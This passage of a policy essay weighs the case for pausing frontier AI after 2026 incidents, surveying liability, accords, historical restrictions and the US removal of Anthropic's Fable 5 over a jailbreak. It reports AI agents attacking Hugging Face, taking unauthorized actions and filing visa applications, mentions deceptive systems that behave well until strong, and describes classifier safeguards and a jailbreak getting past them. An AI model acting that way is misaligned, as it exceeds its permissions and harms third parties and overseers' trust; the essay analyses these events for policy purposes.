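A bigger weakness is that customers mostly care about harm to themselves. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so no customer was using them, and the victims were other companies. A criminal who rents a model to write malware wants it to do exactly what he asks. Zuckerberg's customers reward companies for making models more obedient to their users, which would make this kind of misuse worse.

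Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that Zuckerberg also says Meta will devote a significant majority of its computing power to serving people instead of racing toward recursive self-improvement. If every leading developer did the same and let outsiders verify it, the result would be close to the pacing he says the industry does not need.

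### Restrictions protect the largest companies

Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage regulation and control what it looks like. "And if they can do that, they can prevent competition," he told the Los Angeles Times.

The usual mechanism is a compliance cost that a large company can easily afford. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That is $200 million a year, which is less than 0.5% of Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue but twice the revenue of a startup that earns $100 million a year. A startup could buy a smaller contract, but it would probably still spend a larger share of its revenue than Anthropic does.

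Amodei wants regulation to target frontier companies, which would spare most startups. But a newcomer would face the full cost of regulation just as it became a serious competitor. A general pause could also protect the leaders by stopping everyone while they are ahead. A voluntary pause by the leaders has the opposite effect. The analyst Dan Ives argues that Meta and others can use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). Luria's charge therefore fits proposed laws and industry agreements much better than the pauses companies have made so far.

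Sacks draws the same distinction. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without anyone's permission. He objects to relaxing antitrust law so that they can form a cartel, and to replacing product liability with an approval process. He also doubts that METR, the likely evaluator of their rivals, is independent of Anthropic. The American Conservative reports that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties are a good reason to let other groups evaluate as well, which Zuckerberg also favors, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

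Huang suspects that the companies instead want relief from laws that already apply to them. Amodei's November essay contradicts this, at least on liability. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to pass stricter rules. He does want government help with legally difficult forms of coordination, so Sacks's worry about a cartel is better founded than Huang's suspicion.

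Some people who want to slow AI down share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and he thinks regulation can change the technology's direction. But he objects to Amodei setting the pace while his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Unlike Sacks, who would leave pacing to the companies, Karpf would take it away from them, so someone can object to who runs a pause without objecting to pausing.

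The companies' motives matter less than the design of the rules, because a law can benefit the companies that support it and still prevent a disaster. Legislators can reduce that benefit by limiting any antitrust exemption to safety measures, choosing evaluators whom the companies do not pay, and ending the restrictions once they have served their purpose.

### Benefits arrive later

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Trump expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. If either is even partly right, a pause would harm people who would otherwise have been cured or become richer.

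Whether a pause would save lives overall depends on how much it reduces the danger from AI. As a rough calculation, suppose a one-year training pause delayed a cure for cancer by a full year. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so the delay would lead to up to 10 million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the probability of AI killing everyone by more than 0.125 percentage points. If AI would have prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year from every cause, the threshold would be 0.75 percentage points.

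Someone who shares Huang's estimate of zero risk should oppose this pause, while someone who puts the risk at 10% should support it if it would remove at least an eightieth of that risk. Supporters still have to show that a year's pause would make AI safer, which is far from certain if researchers have no plan for using the time. The comparison also does not support a pause after a jump in unemployment, because the harm it would aim to prevent is much smaller than extinction.

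The assumed one-year delay is probably too long. New drugs still need trials in people, which take years however quickly a model proposes the drugs. Employers can also keep finding uses for existing models. At a Salesforce conference in September, Amodei estimated that companies were using only 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value. He sells the technology and was guessing, but if he is roughly right, productivity could grow for a long time during a training pause. A deployment restriction does more harm in this respect, because it takes away uses that people already have.

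### Hardware accumulates during a pause

If developers stop training but keep buying chips, they will be able to train much larger models when the pause ends. People call this stock of unused capacity a hardware overhang. The objection is that progress would then come in one large jump instead of several smaller steps, which would give everyone less time to adapt. It has four premises:

1. Developers can make a model more capable by training it with more computing power.
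2. The stock of usable hardware keeps growing during the pause.
3. Developers can devote the extra hardware to training soon after the pause ends.
4. One large jump is more dangerous than the same progress in smaller steps, because nobody gets to study the models in between.

Suppose that each year the computing power available for a training run quadruples and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful. Effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, would then grow twelvefold a year. The threefold figure matches the estimate used in MIRI's draft treaty.

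| What stops for two years | Growth in hardware | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute at the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 16 times | 9 times | 144 times |
| Large runs and growth in hardware | None | 9 times | 9 times |
| Large runs and algorithm research | 16 times | None | 16 times |
| All three | None | None | Unchanged |

Without a pause, developers would also reach 144 times their starting point after two years, but they would have reached 12 times that point after the first. In this example, the pause never produces a more capable model sooner than continuous training would. It removes the intermediate model, and with it the chance to find that model's faults while they are still small.

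To defeat the objection completely, governments would have to stop hardware growth and research on better algorithms as well as large training runs. The hardware limit would have to cover chips bought to serve customers, since developers could later switch many of them to training. A less drastic answer is to end the pause gradually. If governments raised the ceiling on training compute in steps and required tests at each one, developers could not use the whole accumulated stock at once. This removes the third premise, but it works only if the rules survive the end of the pause. Plan A is especially vulnerable to the objection because it lets data centers keep growing.

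Luria predicts that if progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google would stop building data centers and "just digest what they have", according to Roytburg. That would undermine the second premise without a government order. But the companies seem likely to stop only if they expect slow progress to last. If they knew that training would resume in two years, they would have good reason to keep building to be ready.

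The objection is also weaker against short pauses. At the assumed rate, the available hardware would grow by only about 17% during a six-week delay like Anthropic's. The objection is strongest against a pause of a year or more that has a fixed end date and no limit on construction.

### Safety research needs frontier models

Opponents also say a pause would deprive safety researchers of the systems they most need to study. Amodei rejects the 2023 proposal for this reason, and compares doing safety research without those systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

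He now uses the same reasoning to support a slowdown. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks researchers have far more to learn from them than they have had time for. Those models would still be available during a training pause. The objection was therefore much stronger in 2023 than it is now, and it would become strong again only if a pause lasted until researchers had learned most of what they can from current models.

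Even if safety research requires frontier models, researchers would need only some access to them. They could learn a great deal from one heavily guarded new model, without several companies racing to build and sell their own. The need for such models is a reason to continue development slowly, or to end a pause eventually, but it does little to justify the present speed. A pause should also exempt small training experiments, because researchers must train models to test new safety training methods.

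### What opponents would do after a shock

Opponents would respond to the particular harm and let the rest of the industry continue.

Huang wants a company that finds its product unsafe to stop and fix it, roughly as OpenAI did during its 11-day stop in September. This is also a pause, but only for the company at fault. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei accepts the need for repair but thinks one company's incident should prompt the others to examine their own operations. Amodei has a point, because Anthropic's agents had also taken unauthorized actions. When several companies use similar methods, an accident at one is evidence about the rest.

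**Liability law.** Sacks expects the threat of lawsuits to make developers careful. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe is already taking this approach, with strict product-liability rules that start on 9 December. Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. In this respect the European rules are tougher than Amodei's proposal, which would hold companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care. However, the European rules compensate individuals, not businesses, so they would not have helped Hugging Face. Liability is also a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability, and thezvi agrees.

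One alternative to a pause is to strengthen defenses by giving defenders a powerful model first, so they can find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. In May, Trump was due to sign an order creating a voluntary framework for developers to share new models with the government before release, partly because of the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reported that he postponed it over concerns that it could shrink the US lead over China. He signed an order for a voluntary scheme within weeks. Concerns about competition can evidently delay even mild alternatives to a pause. Giving defenders a head start also means withholding the model from everyone else, so this measure is itself a brief deployment restriction.

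**Compensate those harmed.** For displaced workers, this mostly means income support. For accidents, one precedent is the US program that compensates people injured by certain vaccines. A small tax on each dose funds it, and claimants do not have to prove the manufacturer was at fault. A similar levy on AI use could pay the victims of a cyberattack even if nobody could tell whose model the attackers had used. But Congress created the vaccine program partly to protect manufacturers from lawsuits that were driving them out of the market, and it limited people's right to sue. AI companies would probably ask for the same protection in return for paying into a fund, which is the kind of legal relief Huang warns against.

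## Do shocks produce restrictions that last?

Past shocks have often produced quick restrictions, but most of the ones that lasted had help from laws, institutions or political movements that already existed. Many supporters of an AI pause expect a sufficiently bad event to make one politically possible where argument alone has failed, while opponents expect governments to repair the harm and let the industry carry on. For the supporters to be right, someone with the power to restrict AI has to act before the alarm fades, and the restriction has to outlast the alarm.

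### Accidents as warning shots

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026, first published in the journal *Philosophy of AI* in 2025) examine how humanity might survive the development of extremely powerful AI. One way is a worldwide ban on research into more capable systems. They see three obstacles to a ban: many people do not believe the danger is that great, the rewards of building AI are tempting, and anyone who stops alone leaves rivals to carry on.

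An accident could change the minds of people who had dismissed the danger. It could also help rivals coordinate by making the capability that caused it an obvious thing to ban. Game theorists call this a Schelling point, an option that people converge on with little negotiation because it stands out. An accident would do much less to reduce the temptation to keep pursuing AI, which would be just as profitable as before.

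Amodei made a similar point about emergencies in a 2024 interview that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne quote. He said that in a world war, governments can get companies to do unprofitable things because everyone understands the emergency, but that with AI "we don't have clear and present danger". Two years later, he gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his reasons for slowing down. So a shock has already influenced at least one important person, though he was already more worried than most.

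A larger accident is more likely to lead to a ban, but only if people can see that an AI system caused it and developers can't prevent a repeat with a small adjustment. Small accidents are common but easy to ignore, while huge ones would convince everybody but are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small accident is 90% likely in the next decade and has a 1% chance of causing a ban. A medium one is 20% likely, with a 20% chance of causing a ban, and a very large one is 2% likely, with an 80% chance. The medium accident then adds 4 percentage points to the probability of a ban, compared with 1.6 for the very large one and 0.9 for the small one. In this example, a medium accident is the most likely cause of a ban, but even that outcome is unlikely.

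The three philosophers recommend "accident leveraging", which means working hard to secure a ban after an accident. They also argue that preventing small accidents could increase the risk of extinction, because the public will see no reason to ban AI if it hasn't caused visible harm.

Their historical examples include the *Hindenburg* disaster of 1937, which they say ended the development of airships, and the Three Mile Island meltdown of 1979. Nobody was injured at Three Mile Island, yet they say that no one has since built an American nuclear power plant from scratch. Georgia Power did start up two new reactors in 2023 and 2024, but it built them beside older ones. Both examples are weaker than they look because the industries were already in difficulty. Airplanes were about to displace passenger airships anyway, and American utilities had been canceling reactor orders for several years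 before 1979, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. AI, by contrast, is attracting heavy investment.

Cappelen and his co-authors themselves give counterexamples, such as cars, which kill over a million people a year and keep getting bigger. The attack on Hugging Face looks more like a car accident than the *Hindenburg* disaster. AI agents clearly caused it, but the damage was small and OpenAI could treat the causes as faults to fix.

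### Labor unrest as an alternative

Writing in the same journal, Sterri and Skjelbred (*Automation and its Discontents*, 2025) agree that survival may require a long ban but doubt that accidents will lead to one. If an AI system kills a few people, those who profit from it can call the failure a technical glitch. If it nearly destroys humanity, the ban may come too late. There may also be no warning, because a deceptive system might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

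The incidents of 2026 weaken this last objection because they gave some warning. Developers caught misbehaving agents long before the agents could do great damage. But those agents did not wait to misbehave until they could do more harm, as a more capable system might.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on job losses instead. If AI replaces workers faster than they can retrain, unemployment rises, and some people give up on retraining because they expect AI to take their next job too. Their anger could unite unions with employers' organizations and small-business owners who also feel threatened, and unions could press for a ban in several countries at once. Governments would then freeze AI at a level that no longer endangered jobs, which would reduce the risk of extinction whether or not they cared about it. Mass redundancies will also be harder for a company to dismiss as a bug than an escaped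 agent would be.

The plan depends on jobs being lost quickly. When jobs disappear gradually, new ones appear, governments calm discontent with small concessions, and workers tend to blame themselves for having the wrong skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban may have to support faster automation in the short run and oppose measures that soften it, such as labor protections, taxes on AI deployment and a basic income. These measures make up most of what people worried about jobs are asking for.

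In a published response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they know of no good example of a government permanently banning automation in some field because of labor unrest. Unrest has mostly just delayed automation. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, failed to keep the machines out. The best exception they can find is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline. That example is doubtful because the law's stated purpose is fire safety, and station owners who wanted to stop a discount competitor had lobbied for it.

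A bigger difficulty is that angry workers in Europe might win a European ban but have little influence on Chinese policy, and a country that kept developing AI would expect to grow faster. Sterri and Skjelbred anticipate this objection, replying that unemployment could rise everywhere at once, or that workers in countries where it rises later could see it coming. This might lead to protests in many countries, but it would lead to a worldwide ban only if the governments most willing to ignore protests also gave in.

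Rapid automation could also make a ban harder to win. Once hospitals, banks and government offices depend on AI, removing it becomes very expensive, and Cappelen and his co-authors say they don't know whether this effect outweighs the extra public anger. That anger could also have worse results than a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, increase international tension, and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI.

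The plan may rely on workers supporting the wrong policy. Limits on deployment would help them more than a training ban, so the movement that Sterri and Skjelbred hope to create would most naturally campaign for those limits. But Sterri and Skjelbred consider a ban on deployment alone the least useful policy and think it would be a temporary victory. They expect investors to keep funding research and work to overturn the ban, and employers to adopt much stronger models all at once when it ended.

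They answer the worry that unrest will come too late by arguing that mass automation should arrive before AI becomes dangerous enough to threaten humanity. Their reasoning is that frontier models need enormous investment, investors want profits, and profits require companies to use AI widely. So far in 2026, dangerous capabilities have come before mass automation. OpenAI has released models with its top danger rating for cyberattack skills, while the clearest damage to employment is still a shortage of jobs for young people in the most exposed occupations. Those models are far from threatening extinction, so the argument could still prove right, but investors have evidently funded the next generation without waiting for mass redundancies.

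### The ethics of relying on harm

Whether it is wrong to rely on harm depends largely on what someone does before it happens. A researcher who drafts a treaty now and publishes it the day after an accident has hurt nobody. But if she discovers a flaw that would let AI agents shut down a hospital's computers, and keeps quiet because a small disaster might lead to a ban, she risks the patients' lives without asking them, for a ban that may never come and may turn out to be unnecessary.

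Sterri and Skjelbred object that accident leveraging seems to involve tolerating more accidents. In their response, Cappelen and colleagues deny that they support causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally relevant sense. They want to put more effort into turning accidents into policy. This is a fair defense of the strategy as they now describe it, but their argument that prevention can backfire remains. Someone who accepted that argument and cared only about extinction would have a reason to leave a known flaw unfixed. The argument is too speculative to justify doing so, because prevention protects people now, and engineers who learn to stop small failures may learn how to stop large ones.

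Sterri and Skjelbred concede that their own strategy is "ethically dubious" but consider it better than taking advantage of accidents. They point out that society normally lets employers replace workers with machines if the workers get proper notice, and that it does so largely because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run.

This defense does not fit their plan very well. An employer who automates wants the savings, and would be happy if every dismissed worker found a better job right away. The plan works only if the workers don't, so its supporters would have to oppose benefits that could help them. If the plan succeeds, it also ends the technological progress whose long-run gains were supposed to excuse the harm.

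Such a plan would also be hard to carry out honestly. Unions are unlikely to follow people who have been lobbying for faster job losses, so Sterri and Skjelbred imagine one group of activists speeding up automation while another builds the coalition against it. They acknowledge that this might fail if it became publicly known, and their published paper already describes it.

Preparing for a shock raises none of these problems. People can write laws, agree on what would justify using them, and work out how to check compliance, while still trying to prevent the shock.

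### Five earlier restrictions

Five cases from other fields give a better idea of what happens after the alarm. All five led to restrictions, so they are not representative of shocks in general, many of which led to none.

| Restriction | What happened | Who acted, and how fast | What it covered | How it ended | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | No accident; biologists feared that moving genes between organisms could create dangerous microbes | Eleven scientists, about a year after colleagues publicly raised the concern | Two types of experiment, voluntarily | After seven months, when a conference agreed on safety rules | Delayed experiments, then several years of strict rules |
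| German nuclear power, 2011 | Meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan | The government within four days; parliament within four months | Eight reactors immediately, the other nine in stages | It became permanent; the last reactors closed in April 2023 | About €2.4 billion in compensation, and more pollution from coal |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories | The White House and health agencies, after about four months | New federal money for making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | After three years, when the government adopted a review process | Delays to about 20 projects, some of which soon got exemptions |
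| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Two crashes killed 346 people | China a day after the second crash, the United States two days later | Nearly 400 aircraft | After 20 months in the United States, once Boeing had changed the aircraft | About $20 billion for Boeing |
| Short selling, 2008 | The bank Lehman Brothers collapsed | British and US regulators within four days | Bets against financial shares, about 800 of them in the United States | After three weeks in the United States and four months in Britain | More expensive trading, with little support for prices |

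The precedent that supporters of an AI pause cite most often, the recombinant DNA moratorium, did not follow a disaster. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most work resume with precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into formal guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, when the feared microbes had not appeared.

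The moratorium worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of them depended on NIH grants. No company risked losing a market worth billions to a rival that ignored the request. A scientist who waited seven months might lose credit for a discovery, but the wait was short and everyone knew that a conference was coming.

Germany's nuclear exit lasted longest, but Fukushima only partly explains it. A previous government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives months before the accident. When Merkel reversed course, she was largely returning to the 2002 policy. Germany also had a large antinuclear movement and a strong Green party. France and Britain kept their reactors after Fukushima, so the accident was decisive only where opponents of nuclear power had almost won already.

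The first shutdown orders were also legally weak. Courts later ruled that the state of Hesse had closed the Biblis plant unlawfully because it had not given the operator a proper hearing. By then, parliament had written the closures into law, so the operator could claim compensation but the plant stayed closed.

A lasting restriction can be a bad one, as the costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out show. Germany burned more coal to replace part of the lost electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the resulting cost at roughly €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. These deaths were much less visible than a meltdown, so they had little influence on the policy.

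When the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, it said at the start that the pause would last until it had reviewed the risks and adopted a policy for approving such work. This took three years. Researchers knew what would end the pause, and officials could not easily restart funding just because attention had moved on. But the pause applied only to federal funding, leaving out private and foreign laboratories, and the new policy did not settle the argument over the research. In 2025, Trump ordered another suspension until his officials had written a stricter policy.

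The grounding of the 737 MAX is the clearest case of a restriction that held until engineers had fixed the problem. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix, there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It still let airlines fly the aircraft while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after a second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so. A regulator can evidently hesitate to act on its own estimate of danger, and other countries can embarrass it by acting first.

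Regulators imposed the short-selling bans quickly, and the bans were legally binding and easy to end. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Regulators feared that they were driving banks toward collapse. The American ban expired three business days after the bank rescue became law. At the end of the year, Christopher Cox, who chaired the agency responsible, said it would not impose the ban again, given what it had since learned. Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano later studied similar bans in 30 countries and found that they made shares harder to trade and mostly failed to hold up prices.

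### Which features would an AI pause have?

Four features help explain why some of these restrictions held: there were few parties to restrain, the restricted object was easy to see (like an airliner or a reactor), a regulator already had the authority to act, and people knew what would have to happen before the restriction ended. None was essential in every case. Nobody could see into every laboratory in 1974, but scientists knew one another's work and the NIH controlled much of the funding. Germany needed no exit condition because parliament wanted a permanent ban.

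The small number of parties is the factor that most favors a lasting restriction on frontier AI. A handful of American and Chinese companies train the most capable models, about as many as ran Germany's reactors and far fewer than the traders who could sell shares short. But these companies compete much more fiercely than the biologists did, and they answer to two rival governments.

Compliance with a training pause would be only partly visible. A large data center is hard to hide, but from outside it looks the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Even an inspector who walked through it might not learn whether a training run had stopped, whereas an inspector at an airport can see that a grounded aircraft is still on the ground.

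The United States has no standing regulator for training comparable to the FAA. The president's June executive order on AI imposes no formal requirements on developers and relies on their voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The government took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days, so it can sometimes restrict a product without a standing regulator. Training is harder to restrict this way because it takes place entirely inside a company, and the German case suggests that improvised orders need a statute behind them fairly soon.

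There is also no agreed condition for ending a pause or restriction. The companies ended their pauses by their own standards, and governments have not set a condition. This gap is probably the easiest to fix before a shock, because officials could decide which tests a model must pass without yet deciding that anyone should stop. The companies would also fear a quick restriction less if they knew what would end it, as Boeing knew that regulators would let the 737 MAX fly again once it met their requirements.

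Fifth, a restriction is easier to tolerate when people can manage without the restricted thing. Airlines could fly other aircraft, and Germany could burn coal in place of nuclear power. During a training pause, people could keep using existing models, which are an excellent substitute for new ones, so a pause should be easier to tolerate than a deployment restriction.

A shock in 2026 would therefore have come when the industry could be restricted but the institutions to restrict it did not exist. The government's response to the summer's incidents gives some idea of what happens in that situation.

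### What governments did after the summer's incidents

None of the main American measures since the attack on Hugging Face requires a developer to stop training. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unauthorized access to other systems, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for oversight. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

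These are sensible controls, and the monitoring targets the kind of failure that led to the attack. But a company that finds a serious problem has agreed only to address it, not to halt training in the meantime, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. The accord does say that its measures could eventually become law, so it may lead to something stronger.

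Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing a State Department spokesman, that its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. By mid-October, the task force was telling AI companies to report such incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A regulator cannot respond to an accident it never hears about, and aviation safety improved partly because airlines and pilots reported near misses. But telling companies to report an incident restricts them much less than telling them to stop what caused it.

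The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day window for answering questions about how the government should handle AI, which closes in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The council's chair, Sacks, is unlikely to advocate a compulsory pause.

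The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies, which now included Musk's SpaceX instead of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House's account of what they agreed.

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
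| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. It calls the deadlines firm but notes that the accord leaves the consequences of missing them unclear. For the board meeting, even the White House promised only that companies would try. The Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) says that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", and it does, because outsiders can check on 1 January whether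 each company has hired an auditor. That check will come more than five months after the attack, whereas regulators on three continents grounded the 737 MAX within three days of its second crash.

The December meeting also dealt with new discoveries by AI companies that had raised fears about the encryption protecting much of the internet. The task force and the companies repeated the government's view that these did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". That view may well be correct. The response also shows how officials are likely to behave in the first days of a shock, when they have to calm people while investigating, and the companies involved have much of the expertise they need.

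Cooperation with China has gone about as far. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, Axios and Reuters reported that month. If an American AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese power company, the channel could help US officials persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel does not limit what either country may train. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. That precedent is encouraging, but the two governments had already been negotiating about tests for years, and both could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from far away.

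State laws do bind companies, though the best-known ones predate the summer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks and to report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers that comply can continue training.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with language from California's law. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that this would remove key measures on potentially harmful models and the bill's higher penalties. In the same week, Trump signed an order intended to discourage states from regulating AI. The version of the RAISE Act that takes effect on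 1 January 2027 relies on published safety plans and incident reports instead of the release ban, which New York dropped months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

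## Can a government take a model off the market?

A government can remove an AI model from sale within hours if the model runs on the servers of companies that must obey its orders. The US Commerce Department did this to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. The department used export-control law because the United States has no statute for recalling an AI model. It withdrew the order 18 days later. Removing the model was easy, but it was much harder to cut off only the people the order named. The order also did not restrict rival models with similar abilities.

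### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations that defend networks and critical software, through a program called Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with stronger safeguards against misuse. The most important were classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

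In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. They found none in over 1,000 hours, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test.

Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then found a narrower jailbreak, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either model without a license, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times'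 *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available.

The order was about foreigners, but it took the model off the market for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials intended this, since they knew Anthropic had no other way to comply. This is plausible, because an official told Axios that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

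### How serious was the flaw?

Officials said the jailbreak gave users of Fable 5 the full cyberattack abilities of Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They may also have feared that a China-linked group would exploit it, though The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this claim comes from anonymous sources.

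Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. It later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

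If these results are right, the order withheld almost nothing that an attacker couldn't already get. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. But it reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, examined the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told lawmakers that the order reflected the government's own evaluation of the risk. When they asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global reported.

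The better argument for the order is that if outsiders could find a minor jailbreak within three days, others might soon find a serious one. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A short delay for that purpose could be worthwhile even if the Amazon finding was harmless.

Anthropic objects that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases. This objection is persuasive because the government never said how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique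 would score low on at least the first measure. Ideally, someone other than the developers would set the final scale, but even a rough one would have let both sides debate how serious the jailbreak was, rather than only whom to trust.

### The warning and the way back

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless and had not taken the government's concerns seriously. According to another official, the company said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. By this account, the company was given no details on the first call and was asked to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

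Outsiders can't settle this dispute from anonymous accounts. But even in the government's version, Anthropic had only a few hours on a Friday to respond to a claim that took two weeks to examine properly.

Mythos 5 came back first, when the government approved it on 26 June for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had more safeguards. This is understandable, because officials can vet 100 known organizations but not millions of individual users.

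Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

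In exchange, The Next Web reports, Anthropic had to promise that it would search for security risks and deal with them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity. It also offered officials early access to future frontier models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research.

These promises went well beyond repairing the flaw. Giving government researchers computing power does not make Fable 5 harder to jailbreak. If an order has no published conditions for lifting it, officials can ask for anything the company will agree to, and a company losing sales every day will agree to a lot.

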